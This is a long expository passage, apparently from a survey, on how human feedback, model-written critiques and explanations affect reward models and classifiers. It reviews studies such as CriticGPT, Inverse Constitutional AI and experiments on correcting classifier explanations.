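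On RM-Bench, a test that includes misleading differences in style, the larger of the two models was right 76.1% of the time, compared with 74.4% for the next best system. On another test, RewardBench, it scored 86.1%, below the 90.4% of an older reward model that gives only scores. These figures compare whole systems with different training data, so they don't isolate the effect of rewarding good reasons. The reference reasons came from a large language model, and a program kept them if they led to the recorded verdict and their quotations were accurate. Passing that check is weaker evidence than a person's statement of why they chose an answer.

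Having reward models write out their reasons may help most where quality is hard to define. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested reward models on 1,800 pairs of creative texts. The texts in each pair were similar in length, grammatically correct and free of factual errors. Reward models that give only a score chose the text people preferred 52.7% of the time, little better than guessing. Those that write an evaluation did considerably better, but the accuracy of both kinds varied greatly between genres.

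### Correcting what a model infers from a choice

A person giving feedback could correct the system's guess at their reason instead of writing one from scratch. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested this in two experiments, one with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and one with 449 choosing between films. A language model first proposed reasons for choosing each option in many pairs, then condensed them into ten dimensions, such as privacy for the dilemmas and emotional depth for the films. Each participant made 20 choices. After each choice, some participants saw three inferences about their preferences, for instance that they love emotional depth. One group could keep or remove each inference, and another could change its strength on a five-step scale.

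The table shows how much the corrections improved predictions of the participants' other choices, in percentage points, compared with a model that used the same choices and dimensions without the corrections.

| Type of correction | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Keep or remove | +4.5 | −0.7 |
| Change the strength | +2.3 | +2.6 |

The dimensions helped more than the corrections did. In a third group, who only made choices, using the ten named dimensions instead of ten random ones improved predictions by 8.1 points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. The corrections also took extra effort, so a few more choices might have improved predictions as much. Corrections helped most after the first few choices, and less as choices accumulated. Editing words in EluciDebug was likewise most useful when there were few labelled messages.

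In all four cases, participants on average preferred the profiles that included their corrections, even for films in the keep-or-remove group, where the corrections did not improve predictions.

Neither experiment involved a chatbot's answers. Wojtowicz and colleagues did derive 15 dimensions for such answers, including conciseness and depth, but these captured only 6% of the variation between answers, compared with about 15% for dilemmas and films. People correcting a profile built on these dimensions could not comment on most of the differences between two answers.

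### Critiques that help people judge

A person judging answers can't object to an error they haven't noticed. A clerk who doesn't know the repair schedule, for example, may prefer a draft with the wrong date to one with no date. Some developers therefore give the judge a critique, a written comment from a language model that points out possible faults in an answer. The critique explains why the answer may deserve a low rating but not how the model produced it, so even a correct critique provides no evidence about shortcuts inside the model.

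Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, asked people to list the flaws in summaries of long texts. For half of the reviews, a language model provided eight critiques that the reviewer could adopt, edit or ignore. The summaries came from the same model, from people who tried to write good ones, and from people who deliberately included a hard-to-spot flaw.

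Reviewers with critiques found about 50% more flaws and took little extra time. They found at least one flaw in 78% of the model's summaries, up from 54% without critiques, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. The extra criticisms could have been wrong, so the flaws planted in misleading summaries are a better test. Reviewers found these 45% of the time with critiques and 27% without. The people who wrote the misleading summaries accepted 71% of the criticisms from assisted reviewers and 73% of those from unassisted ones, so the critiques did not make reviewers less careful.

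These people were listing flaws, but reward models usually learn from comparisons. Saunders and colleagues had first tried giving critiques to people who compared answers, and measured their accuracy against the judgements of five unassisted people. Critiques written by people improved accuracy, but the gains from model-written critiques were too small to distinguish from noise. The study's main result therefore doesn't show that this model's critiques would have improved ordinary preference data.

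The model's critiques also left out some flaws it could detect. When the researchers used the model to choose the best of several summaries, its yes-or-no judgements of whether a summary had flaws worked better than its written critiques. Larger models did not clearly close this gap.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to critique computer code written by ChatGPT. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into the code, described each one, and then rated several critiques of the altered program. The researchers used the ratings to train a reward model, which they then used to train the critic. To keep the task difficult, they asked contractors to choose bugs that an earlier critic had missed in at least one of three attempts.

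Other contractors, with a median of five years' experience in the programming language, wrote their own critiques, typically spending 50 minutes on each. CriticGPT found many more of the inserted bugs than they did. On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors who did not know the source of each critique preferred CriticGPT's to human ones 63% of the time. But CriticGPT also reported more nonexistent bugs and made more trivial complaints. Longer critiques identified more real bugs but also more false ones, and McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance would produce the best training data.

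Having contractors edit CriticGPT's comments reduced the false alarms. They often deleted comments and less often added their own. Their critiques covered serious problems about as completely as CriticGPT's, and more completely than those of people working alone. These critiques contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's but more than those of people working alone. The contractors therefore helped mainly by filtering comments rather than by finding more bugs.

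McAleese and colleagues also applied the critic to ChatGPT training data, mostly unrelated to code, that one person had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique and found a serious fault in 24% of cases. Second reviewers who worked without critiques found serious faults in 6% of "flawless" answers. These percentages are not directly comparable because the first covers only answers the critic had flagged, so the difference reflects both the selection of suspicious answers and the help reviewers got from an explanation of what might be wrong.

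People did the rating in both studies, so the evidence on error-finding is fairly direct. Neither study shows that finding more errors led to a better language model. McAleese and colleagues considered training one model with critique-assisted feedback and another without it, but this was too expensive. They warn that critics may introduce consistent biases, which could do more harm in training than people's scattered mistakes.

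### Describing what the feedback rewards

All these methods change how people give feedback. Developers also have large collections of choices recorded without reasons, and nobody can read them all. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), for example, describes a collection of 26 million pairs that people and language models labelled together. A short description of what such a collection rewards would let developers notice bad patterns before training on them.

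*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) summarises a collection of judgements as a list of principles. The name refers to the way the method reverses constitutional AI, in which a language model judges answers according to written principles.

1. A language model sees a pair of answers and the person's choice, and proposes principles that would explain it, such as "select the more polite output".
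2. The program groups similar principles together.
3. It keeps one principle from each group.
4. A language model applies each remaining principle to all the pairs, voting for one of the answers or marking the principle as irrelevant.
5. The program discards principles that are rarely relevant, ranks the rest by their right votes minus their wrong ones, and keeps the best.

A principle that applies to 200 pairs and matches the person's choice in 140 of them has a score of 140 − 60 = 80.

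To test the principles, Findeis and colleagues gave them to a language model and measured how often its choices matched people's on new pairs. On one collection, GPT-4o's choices already matched people's so often that the principles could hardly help. The researchers then reversed all the people's choices. GPT-4o matched the reversed choices 27% of the time without principles and 66% of the time with principles derived from just 65 pairs, so the principles contained information about the data.

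They also looked for undesirable patterns in three collections of human choices. The table shows how often each principle predicted the choice when it applied, and the brackets give the share of pairs it applied to.

| Principle: choose the answer that | AlpacaEval | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| is too long | 52% (80%) | 57% (97%) | 58% (97%) |
| has a numbered list | 73% (12%) | 62% (46%) | 72% (18%) |
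| puts neutrality before information | 50% (2%) | 41% (10%) | 58% (46%) |

The preference for length is weak but affects nearly every pair in two of the collections, so a reward model has many opportunities to learn it. But people didn't necessarily want long answers. The clerk chose a long draft because of its date, and many such choices would produce the same statistic. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that their principles may only correlate with people's reasons, and that different lists of principles could explain the same choices equally well.

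Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, start with the answers rather than people's choices between them. They convert each answer in a pair into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, subtract one list from the other, and use a sparse autoencoder to break the difference into recognisable features. Each dataset gets 32 features, about four of which are active in a typical pair. A language model names each feature from examples, and another checks the name against new pairs. A statistical model then estimates how each feature changes an answer's chance of being chosen, holding the difference in length constant.

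Developers can learn from comparisons that a person cares about a feature only if that feature differs between the answers. If both drafts always included a repair date, they could not learn from the clerk's choices that the clerk cares about dates. They can check for this by examining the features separately from the choices, before they pay anyone to compare answers.

Predictions of people's choices from the features achieved about two thirds of a reward model's improvement over chance. Movva and colleagues also had 5,000 explanations that people had written for their choices, which the method did not use. A language model judged that 60.4% of these explanations matched at least one feature active in the pair, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features. The features therefore reflect some of people's stated reasons, but the comparison is loose because accidental matches are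 common.

### Correcting the data

One description revealed a safety problem in the votes on LMArena, a website where visitors compare chatbots. Refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, even though many of these refusals were appropriate responses to harmful requests. Movva and colleagues reversed the choice in the 1,000 pairs where this feature was strongest and trained a small reward model on the edited data. Its accuracy on a set of safety questions rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would give 25%), and its other scores stayed about the same.

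This closely resembles the clerk's correction, but the visitors who made those choices may have meant them. Reversing the choices overrules their preferences, which may be justified for dangerous requests but would be harder to defend for matters of taste. The test also measured a reward model's judgements, not the behaviour of a chatbot trained with it.

In the Community Alignment dataset, emphasising environmental sustainability lowered an answer's chance of being chosen by 34 points, although 75% of the people choosing described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. The examples suggest that they rejected these answers because sustainability was irrelevant to the question. Their choices were reasonable, so reversing them would be wrong, but a reward model could learn from them to penalise the subject everywhere. Adding questions for which sustainability is relevant would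 be a better correction, because the data would then no longer support that shortcut.

Some patterns reflect real differences between people, so developers need not correct them for everyone. Most people in the same collection preferred lists to paragraphs, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. Movva and colleagues adjusted this one preference for each person, which slightly improved predictions of their choices. Because the feature has a name, developers can personalise the format of answers without also personalising for political preferences.

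### Reward models with readable parts

Developers can also build the reward model from named parts. The model in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) calculates its score from autoencoder features, each with a visible weight. In principle, a developer could set an unwanted weight to zero, much as the clerk did with the address in naive Bayes. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) instead divides the reward model into 20 specialised parts, one of which handles requests for advice about personal, professional or academic problems. These parts had more coherent descriptions than the features from Movva and colleagues' method, and the model remained accurate.

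A readable name can still mislead. In the autoencoder model, one feature with a positive weight is labelled "guidance and support", but the texts that activate it include a polite offer to help with something else. A developer who kept the feature for its label might be rewarding courteous endings rather than useful advice. *SparseRM* (2025) lists features that help a small reward model recognise truthful answers, with labels such as "negation or disagreement" and "WRONG, untrue remarks". These features may detect false statements, or only the words people use to discuss falsehood. To find out, a developer would have to test them on false statements that contain no such words.

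## Do people give better feedback when they see an explanation?

Explanations lead people to make some corrections they would not otherwise make, such as the clerk's objection to the tenant's address. But reading explanations takes time, and a convincing one may persuade people that a wrong answer is right. Only experiments can show whether explanations improve feedback on balance.

### The comparison that would answer the question

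Suppose the housing association asks many clerks to each correct an identical copy of its sorter. They all get the same messages and half an hour to work. A random half of the clerks see an explanation with each prediction. Within each half, some clerks can correct only the category, while others can also name words that should or should not count. The association retrains each copy on its clerk's feedback and tests all the copies on the same new messages.

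A study that leaves out any of these four groups can't separate the effect of explanations from the effect of richer feedback. In the EluciDebug experiment, for example, people had either both explanations and word editing or neither, so the editing group's greater benefit per action may have come only from the editing. To rule this out, the experiment also needed a group that named words without seeing which ones the model used, and a group that saw the explanations but could only label, because explanations may change how carefully people label.

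An explanation normally comes with the model's prediction, which may influence people by itself, so some of the clerks who don't see explanations should still see the prediction. The groups should also get equal time rather than equal numbers of messages. If explanations double the time a clerk spends on each message, a clerk without them could correct twice as many in the same time.

### Naming words with and without an explanation

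In *No Explainability without Accountability* (2020), Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues came close to this design with two experiments, each with 180 online workers. Participants reviewed 20 emails that a naive Bayes classifier had sorted into hockey and baseball. Half of the participants saw highlights on the three words that most influenced each prediction. A third of the participants gave the classifier no feedback, a third confirmed or corrected its answers, and a third named the three most useful words in each email and the sport they indicated. The classifier had learned from only 16 emails in the first experiment and from 200 in the second.

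Smith-Renner and colleagues updated the classifiers with each person's feedback only after that person had finished. They either added the 20 labelled emails to the training data or adjusted the weight of each named word, raising it by 20% for the chosen sport and lowering it by 20% for the other. The table shows the average accuracy on new emails.

| Classifier | Before feedback | After label feedback | After word feedback |
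|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 16 emails | 76.5% | 83.6% | 86.2% |
| Trained on 200 emails | 94.4% | 95.1% | 95.8% |

Explanations made almost no difference to these figures, changing accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points for both kinds of feedback and both classifiers. If the first experiment had included only the two groups in the EluciDebug study, it would have shown an advantage of about 2.6 points for people with explanations and word feedback. Readers might then have credited the explanations with an advantage that came entirely from the word feedback.

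The explanations did affect which words people chose. With the weaker classifier, 28% of the words named by people who saw explanations were among the classifier's top three, compared with 21% for people who did not. With the stronger classifier, the shares were 52% and 40%. Some people may have picked words because they were highlighted. This did no measurable harm here, but it could if the highlighted words were misleading.

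However, explanations had little opportunity to help in these experiments. The participants already knew the subject well and misjudged only 1% of the emails. They could name useful words but had no direct way to reject a bad one. Smith-Renner and colleagues had also removed the sender lines so that the classifier could not learn from email addresses, the same fault that the clerk's explanation revealed. Participants also never saw how their feedback changed the classifier, so they could not try a correction and then revise it. The results are good evidence that people don't need explanations to name obvious words, but little evidence about whether explanations help people find shortcuts.

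Explanations had a much clearer effect on opinions, making people's judgments of both the weaker and the stronger classifier more accurate. With the weaker classifier, explanations increased frustration and reduced trust, while the chance to give feedback reduced frustration and increased trust. When people gave reasons for their frustration ratings, 81% of those who had seen explanations wrote that the weaker classifier was not good enough, compared with 26% of those who had not. With the stronger classifier, 80% of those who had seen explanations wrote that it was good enough, compared with 65% of the others.

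Smith-Renner and colleagues recommend against showing explanations without letting people respond, and against asking for detailed feedback without showing an explanation. People who had to name words without seeing an explanation trusted the stronger classifier less than people who saw no explanation and gave no feedback. These are good reasons to offer both explanations and a way to give feedback if the aim is to keep users satisfied, but the accuracy results do not justify adding explanations.

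### Agreeing with the model's mistakes

In *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)*, Ghai, Liao and colleagues (2020) examined how explanations affect the labels people give. Their model used census data such as age, education and occupation to predict whether a person earned more than $80,000 a year. Of the 36 online workers in the analysis, 12 labelled records without help, 12 labelled them with the model's prediction shown, and 12 labelled them with both the prediction and an explanation shown.

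The explanation was a bar chart of the five features that most influenced the prediction. The model was a logistic regression, so each feature's influence was exactly its value multiplied by its weight. Another bar showed the "base chance", the model's starting point before it considers any features. The base chance was negative because most people earn less than $80,000.

Each participant taught two versions of the model, labelling 20 records for each. The early version had learned from two labelled records, and the late version from 200 more with correct labels. The program always picked the record the model was least certain about and retrained the model after every answer. Participants who saw explanations could also rate them and comment on them, but only the labels were used for training. The experiment therefore tests whether seeing explanations leads to better labels, but not whether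 correcting explanations improves the model.

| | No prediction shown | Prediction | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early: correct labels | 66.7% | 62.1% | 63.3% |
| Early: labels that matched the prediction | 55.0% | 58.3% | 62.9% |
| Early: change in model accuracy (points) | +13.7 | +11.7 | +11.8 |
| Late: correct labels | 54.2% | 58.8% | 55.0% |
| Late: labels that matched the prediction | 47.9% | 55.8% | 60.0% |
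| Late: change in model accuracy (points) | +0.1 | +0.2 | −0.2 |

The three groups did not differ significantly in how much they improved the model. People who saw explanations agreed with the model most often, but their labels were no more accurate on average.

The averages don't show that explanations affected people differently depending on how well they knew the task. Ghai and colleagues measured this knowledge with 20 practice questions about income, which everyone answered before the experiment. Compared with seeing only predictions, seeing explanations led high scorers to label more accurately but led low scorers to label less accurately and accept more of the model's wrong predictions. The researchers had expected explanations to help the less knowledgeable people most.

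Anchoring is the pull towards a judgement that somebody has already seen. An explanation helps people check a model's answer only if they can tell a good reason from a bad one. To anyone else, it may make the answer look better supported. For example, if a model classifies a tenant's thank-you note as a complaint "because of the sender", a new clerk might assume that the office has a rule about that tenant. Anchoring does more damage in training than in ordinary use because the model then learns from a label that confirms its mistake.

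The finding about knowledge is uncertain, however. Ghai and colleagues had only 12 people in each group, tested how explanations interacted with several personal traits, and removed the interactions that were not significant. The results for label accuracy and mistaken agreement have p-values of 0.03 and 0.05, which is weak evidence after so many tests. The danger is still plausible enough to take seriously. To reduce it, Ghai and colleagues suggest showing only part of an explanation, without revealing the answer, or asking people for their own judgement first.

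The best evidence for explanations comes from the comments that the model did not use. People who saw only predictions mostly wrote about the person's occupation. People who saw explanations commented on a wider range of features and often noticed surprising ones, such as being female, which counted against a high income in one chart. They left 258 comments, of which 142 contained usable feedback. In 81 of these they wanted to change a feature's weight, and in 28 they wanted to add or remove a feature or reverse its direction. In the rest they compared or combined features, questioned how the model reached its decision, or remarked that the explanations were changing.

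These comments would be difficult to use in training. People typically wanted to adjust a single feature and said whether it should count more or less, but not by how much, as in "marital status should be weighted somewhat less". Only one participant mentioned a feature missing from the chart, so an explanation may draw attention away from the features it omits. Ratings are easier to use. People rated the explanations of correct predictions higher than those of wrong ones, so even a simple score could provide some information about the model's mistakes.

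Explanations also helped people judge when the model was ready, which could help them decide when to stop training. On a five-point scale, average trust in the group with explanations rose from 2.42 for the early version to 2.99 for the late one, significantly more than in the group that saw no predictions. However, explanations increased mental effort among people who knew something about AI, perhaps because they examined the explanations more carefully. Explanations also reduced satisfaction among people who do not enjoy demanding mental tasks.

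### Does correcting a model make people trust it less?

People who correct a model's mistakes may come to think worse of it. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) had 153 online workers review 90 photographs in which a program had supposedly drawn boxes around human faces. The researchers had prepared the boxes themselves, with errors in 18 of the photographs. Some participants only judged whether the boxes in each photograph were right. Others also added missing boxes and deleted wrong ones, and the researchers told them that the program would learn from this between rounds. Over three rounds, the program's accuracy rose from 70% to 90%, fell from 90% to 70%, or stayed at 80%, depending on the group.

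People who corrected the boxes gave lower estimates of the program's accuracy and trusted it less, even when it was improving. The effect was modest, with correcting accounting for about 5% of the variation in trust. The researchers suggest that people remembered the mistakes better because they had spent more time on them.

The people who made corrections also differed from the others in expecting the program to learn and having to wait 45 seconds between rounds while it supposedly did so. Honeycutt and colleagues' 2026 study separated the effects of correcting and expecting updates by adding people who corrected boxes without expecting updates and people who expected updates without correcting anything. The program's accuracy stayed at 80% for all 107 participants. Expecting updates made no difference. People who corrected boxes had a more negative view of how the program had changed, but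 their trust and their estimates of its accuracy were not significantly lower. This makes the effect on trust less certain, although the study is not an independent test because two of its four groups came from the 2020 experiment.

Neither experiment with faces showed people any explanations. In the 2026 study's two experiments with textbook passages, everyone saw the five words that most influenced each prediction, so these experiments can't measure what difference an explanation makes. Correcting the answers or the words made no significant difference to trust, perceived accuracy or the perceived relevance of the words. Honeycutt and colleagues propose that people can reasonably differ over which words matter most, so changing the words feels more like teaching the system to think the way they do than like fixing an obvious mistake. This may be right, but the face and text experiments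 also differed in the material, the number of examples and whether people saw explanations, and any of these could account for the different results.

### How a sensible edit can make a model worse

Someone who edits a model's features has to anticipate how the change will affect cases they have not seen. Wu, Weld and Heer (2019), in *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, tested this with 25 people who had taken machine learning courses or built models. Each received a classifier trained on 400 film reviews to tell positive reviews from negative ones. They went through 56 words one at a time and decided whether the classifier should keep using each one. The screen showed ten excerpts containing the word and the classifier's F1 score with and without it, measured on 100 other reviews. The program retrained the classifier after each removal.

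Participants removed about half of the words. The average score on the 100 reviews rose from 0.767 to 0.807. Participants saw the improvement on their screens, so they would have believed that they were making progress. On 2,500 reviews not used in the editing, the score fell from 0.774 to 0.763. That fall could be due to chance, but there was no sign of improvement on these reviews.

A score based on 100 reviews depends heavily on luck. If removing a word happens to correct the predictions for two of those reviews, the score rises even if the word is useful in other reviews. Someone who keeps only the changes that raise the score will accumulate lucky gains that disappear on new reviews. This is overfitting, as when a program fits its training data too closely, but here a person contributes to it.

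An edit can also go wrong without any score. Suppose the clerk looks through misfiled messages and finds several sarcastic complaints, such as "Thanks for another cold weekend", that the sorter put with the ordinary mail because of the word "thanks". The clerk makes the sorter ignore that word. In the next 1,000 messages, "thanks" would have decided the category of 50, 35 correctly and 15 wrongly. The edit corrects the 15 but misfiles the 35, so 20 more messages are misfiled and accuracy falls by two percentage points. The edit was sensible given what the clerk saw, but a list of misfiled messages contains only the cases in which a cue failed. The clerk's objection to the tenant's address was safer because it was based on general knowledge about what makes a message a complaint.

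People may also approve a feature they should have questioned. If complaints in the training data happened to arrive mostly on Mondays, the explanation might list "Monday" as a reason. A clerk might confirm it because it seems plausible, since people may have waited all weekend to write. The system would then treat the approval as new evidence, although it only repeats a coincidence the model had already learned.

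Wu and colleagues ran 97,200 simulations to see whether their result depended on the classifier or data. The simulated users judged words by their emotional tone, by the change in score, or by a mixture of the two that imitated the real participants. None of these approaches improved performance on average. Edits tended to help slightly when there were 500 texts for training and scoring, and to do harm when there were 5,000. The simulated users who ignored the scores did no better, so editing to raise the score can't be the only problem.

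The experiment does not show whether the excerpts and scores improved people's decisions, because nobody made the decisions without them. It also limited how much people could improve the classifier. The 56 words were the most informative in the data, so there was little reason to expect that removing many of them would help. The classifier used thousands of two- and three-word phrases as well, so it could still use "a great film" after somebody removed "great". Wu and colleagues suggest showing people a broader picture of the model before inviting edits, and asking them about larger matters, such as the quality of the training data, instead of individual words.

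### Why the results differ

The table summarises the experiments. It counts an effect on the model only if the researchers retrained a real model with people's feedback.

| Study | Task and participants | Comparison | Effect on the model | Effect on the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith-Renner and colleagues, weaker model | Hockey or baseball; 178 online workers | Explanation or none, with no feedback, labels or words | No difference from explanations | Explanations increased frustration and reduced trust |
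| Smith-Renner and colleagues, stronger model | Hockey or baseball; 180 online workers | Same | No difference from explanations | Trust depended on the combination of explanation and feedback |
| Ghai and colleagues | High or low income; 36 online workers | No prediction, prediction, or prediction with explanation | No significant difference | Trust matched model quality better; signs of anchoring |
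| Honeycutt and colleagues, 2020 | Finding faces; 153 online workers | Judging or correcting, without explanations | Not tested | Correcting reduced trust and perceived accuracy |
| Honeycutt and colleagues, 2026 | Textbook passages; 144 online workers and 94 students | No corrections, answers, or answers and words, all with explanations | Not tested | No significant difference |
| Wu and colleagues | Film reviews; 25 people with machine learning experience | Before and after editing | No improvement on new reviews | Not compared |

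Expertise may explain some of the differences, but the kind of expertise matters. In Ghai and colleagues' experiment, people who knew more about incomes benefited from explanations. Wu and colleagues' participants had training in machine learning but still made edits that failed to generalise. They weighed a word's emotional tone about three times as heavily as the reported score, and 100 online workers in a separate experiment did almost exactly the same. Knowing the subject does not guarantee a benefit either, since the people sorting sports emails knew it well and gained nothing from explanations, perhaps because they needed no help. To benefit, a person has to know enough to recognise a bad reason but not so much that the explanation adds nothing.

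Feedback improves a weak model more than a strong one. Word feedback raised the weaker sports classifier's accuracy by 9.7 points and the stronger one's by 1.4, and the income model stopped improving once it had learned from 200 labels. But explanations had almost no benefit for either sports classifier, so model quality does not explain when explanations improve feedback. It does explain people's reactions, because explanations show them the bad reasons behind a weak model's predictions and the good reasons behind a strong model's.

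These experiments provide little evidence about how the type of explanation affects feedback, since nearly all of them used the words or features that mattered most to a simple model. *EXMOS* (2024) studied global explanations, which describe a model as a whole, in a system that lets healthcare experts change the training data by hand or with automated tools. The tools encouraged people to explore the system and helped them understand the model and its explanations. The paper recommends offering both manual and automated options because people want different amounts of control. It also calls for experiments that test each option separately, because its own results do not separate their effects.

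A more important limitation is that every experiment that measured an effect on the model used test data from the same source as the training data. Removing a shortcut would probably not have raised the score on such data, yet shortcuts are the faults that explanations should help most with. Teso and Kersting tested planted shortcuts, but with simulated corrections, and the FIND experiments had no group that worked without seeing what the network had learned.

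Peng and colleagues' study of failing robots comes closest to a direct test. Explanations helped people identify the cause of a failure, but they nearly revealed the answer. To test whether ordinary explanations help in the same way, researchers could give the four groups of clerks a sorter that relies on the tenant's address, then compare the retrained sorters on mail where the address no longer predicts a complaint.

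## Why can a corrected explanation leave the model's behaviour unchanged?

Suppose the clerk objects to the sorter using the tenant's address, the association retrains the sorter, and the address disappears from the reasons on the screen. The sorter may still classify the tenant's next thank-you note as a complaint. The original explanation may not have shown everything the sorter depended on. Training may have changed the explanation but not the dependence on the address, or the sorter may have replaced the address with another shortcut. These three failures look the same on the screen but need different remedies.

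### Causes that the explanation does not show

An explanation can miss a cause when several cues support the same answer. Suppose the tenant's messages always contain the same address, signature and phone number, and each adds 3 to the score that the sorter converts into the probability of a complaint. The words of the thank-you note subtract 1, so the total is 8, which gives a probability of 99.97%. Deleting the address lowers the score to 5, which still gives 99.3%, so the address gets an attribution of only 0.006. The signature and the phone number get the same. Each looks unimportant on its own, but deleting all three would lower the probability to 27%.

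In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) found this problem in a network that told cats from dogs. A program had added eight shortcuts to the pictures, such as a tint and a border. Randomising one shortcut rarely changed the network's answer, because the other seven outweighed it. In three of five training runs, a test that counted changed answers detected none of the eight. Measuring the change in the score instead of the answer revealed all of them. In the thank-you note, the same measurement would give 3 for each cue.

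People may also overlook a cause because they don't know to look for it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs. They added a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the images of one class. They called a classifier faulty if adding this signal to other images made it assign more than 85% of them to that class, and sound if it assigned fewer than 10%.

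Heat maps usually highlighted the tag when it was in the picture, but they also did so for classifiers without the fault. Adebayo and colleagues compared each map with an ideal one that marked only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. For dogs, maps based on simple gradients scored 0.71 with faulty classifiers and 0.76 with fault-free ones, so a highlighted tag was no evidence of a fault. The maps did not reliably reveal the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it. No map can highlight a tag that isn't in the picture, so a person who inspects only ordinary pictures is unlikely to discover the shortcut.

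The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate how likely they were to recommend using a dog classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some received a warning about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | No warning: sound model | No warning: faulty model | Warning: sound model | Warning: faulty model |
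|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Importance of named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only people who had the warning and saw the importance of concepts rejected the faulty model. The explanations had some effect on the others. Without a warning, people rated the faulty model 3 if they saw any explanation and 4 if they saw none. Those shown training examples may have been sceptical in general, since they also gave the sound model 3, but those shown heat maps or concepts rated the sound model higher. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may be able to detect unknown shortcuts. To correct a model, however, a person also has to identify what is wrong, and someone who feels uneasy about a classifier but can't say why doesn't know what to mark on the screen.

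### Better heat maps, worse predictions

Each explanation method measures only part of a model's behaviour, and training can change that part alone. The gradient penalty, for instance, concerns the response to a tiny change in the input. Let *x* be 1 if a message comes from the tenant's address and 0 if it doesn't, and suppose that a neural network adds

3(3*x*² − 2*x*³)

to the complaint score. The derivative is 18*x*(1 − *x*), which is zero at both 0 and 1, the only values that occur. The penalty is therefore zero, and the explanation gives the address no influence. But changing *x* from 0 to 1 still adds 3 to the score. For a message that would otherwise score −1, this raises the probability of a complaint from 27% to 88%.

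Dembinsky and colleagues' gradient-based corrections, which improved explanations much more than accuracy, may have had a similar problem. In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) tested whether better heat maps and better predictions go together. They trained one network to detect enlarged hearts in chest X-rays from two collections. In training, 90% of the sick patients came from one collection, and in testing 90% came from the other, so a network that merely recognised the collection would do badly. They trained another network to detect pneumonia, where the shortcut was the direction of the X-ray (front to back or back to front).

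For hearts, a circular mask excluded the edges of the picture. For pneumonia, the masks were boxes around the affected areas. The researchers compared several ways to use them:

- The gradient penalty and a variant called GradMask discourage sensitivity to anything outside the mask.
- Another method trains the network only on pictures with scrambled pixels outside the mask.
- ActDiff shows the network both versions of each picture and penalises differences between its internal responses to them.

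In the table, accuracy is the chance that the network scores a random sick patient higher than a random healthy one, so guessing gives 0.5. Overlap measures, from 0 to 1, how well the most highlighted pixels match the mask.

| Method | Hearts: accuracy | Hearts: overlap | Pneumonia: accuracy | Pneumonia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
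| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Scrambled pictures only | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |

For pneumonia, GradMask produced the best heat maps, but its predictions were no better than guessing. ActDiff made the best predictions, though its maps were slightly worse than the uncorrected network's. The uncorrected network's accuracy of 0.20 means that it was relying on the direction of the X-ray. With GradMask, accuracy rose to 0.49, which means that the network had mostly stopped relying on direction but had not learned to recognise pneumonia.

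Heat maps and accuracy did improve together on artificial pictures in which the shortcut was a small box in one corner. But a mask can't exclude the direction of an X-ray, which isn't confined to one place and affects the relevant region too, like the colour tint that Dembinsky and colleagues tested. Viviano and colleagues caution that they used small samples and extreme differences between training and test data. Even so, their results make a heat map poor evidence of whether a correction worked, since heat maps and predictions can each improve without the other.

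Correcting for a shortcut that doesn't exist can also lower accuracy. When the collection did not predict heart disease, the uncorrected network had an accuracy of 0.93, compared with 0.63 for ActDiff.

### Reasons that a language model can't use

A person's reason may be right and still have no effect because the model can't connect it to the task. Hase and Bansal (2021) studied this with artificial data in *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*. Each input was a list of numbers, and the answer depended on whether one number occurred more often than another. The pair to compare varied between lists, and each explanation gave two pairs, one of them correct. For each new list, a program retrieved explanations of earlier lists and gave them to the language model RoBERTa. With 5,000 explained examples, the model was right more than 98% of the time. Without explanations, it was right about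 62% of the time, and 50,000 examples raised this to 87%.

The researchers then tested whether explanations could steer the model away from a shortcut. In the training data, the irrelevant pair always gave the same answer as the relevant one, and the explanations named only the relevant pair. Accuracy on new lists, where the pairs often gave different answers, stayed at around 75%, which a model can reach by using both pairs without distinguishing between them. A human reader would take the two extra numbers as an instruction to count those and ignore the others, but the model received them as part of the list, and nothing in the training data showed that they were an instruction.

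Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of three real datasets, one of sentence pairs and two about relations between people or things. On one of them, doubling the number of ordinary labelled examples to 10,000 raised accuracy by 1.3 points. Hase and Bansal suggest that at least one of six conditions was missing. An explanation must give the model information it can't easily infer, apply to other examples, and take a form the model can learn to interpret. Some simple feature must link explanations to new examples. The model and the retrieval program must each work reasonably well before the other can learn from it. The model used, RoBERTa, is small by current standards. Hase and Bansal expected later models to interpret explanations better, but to need them less because they would already have learned more.

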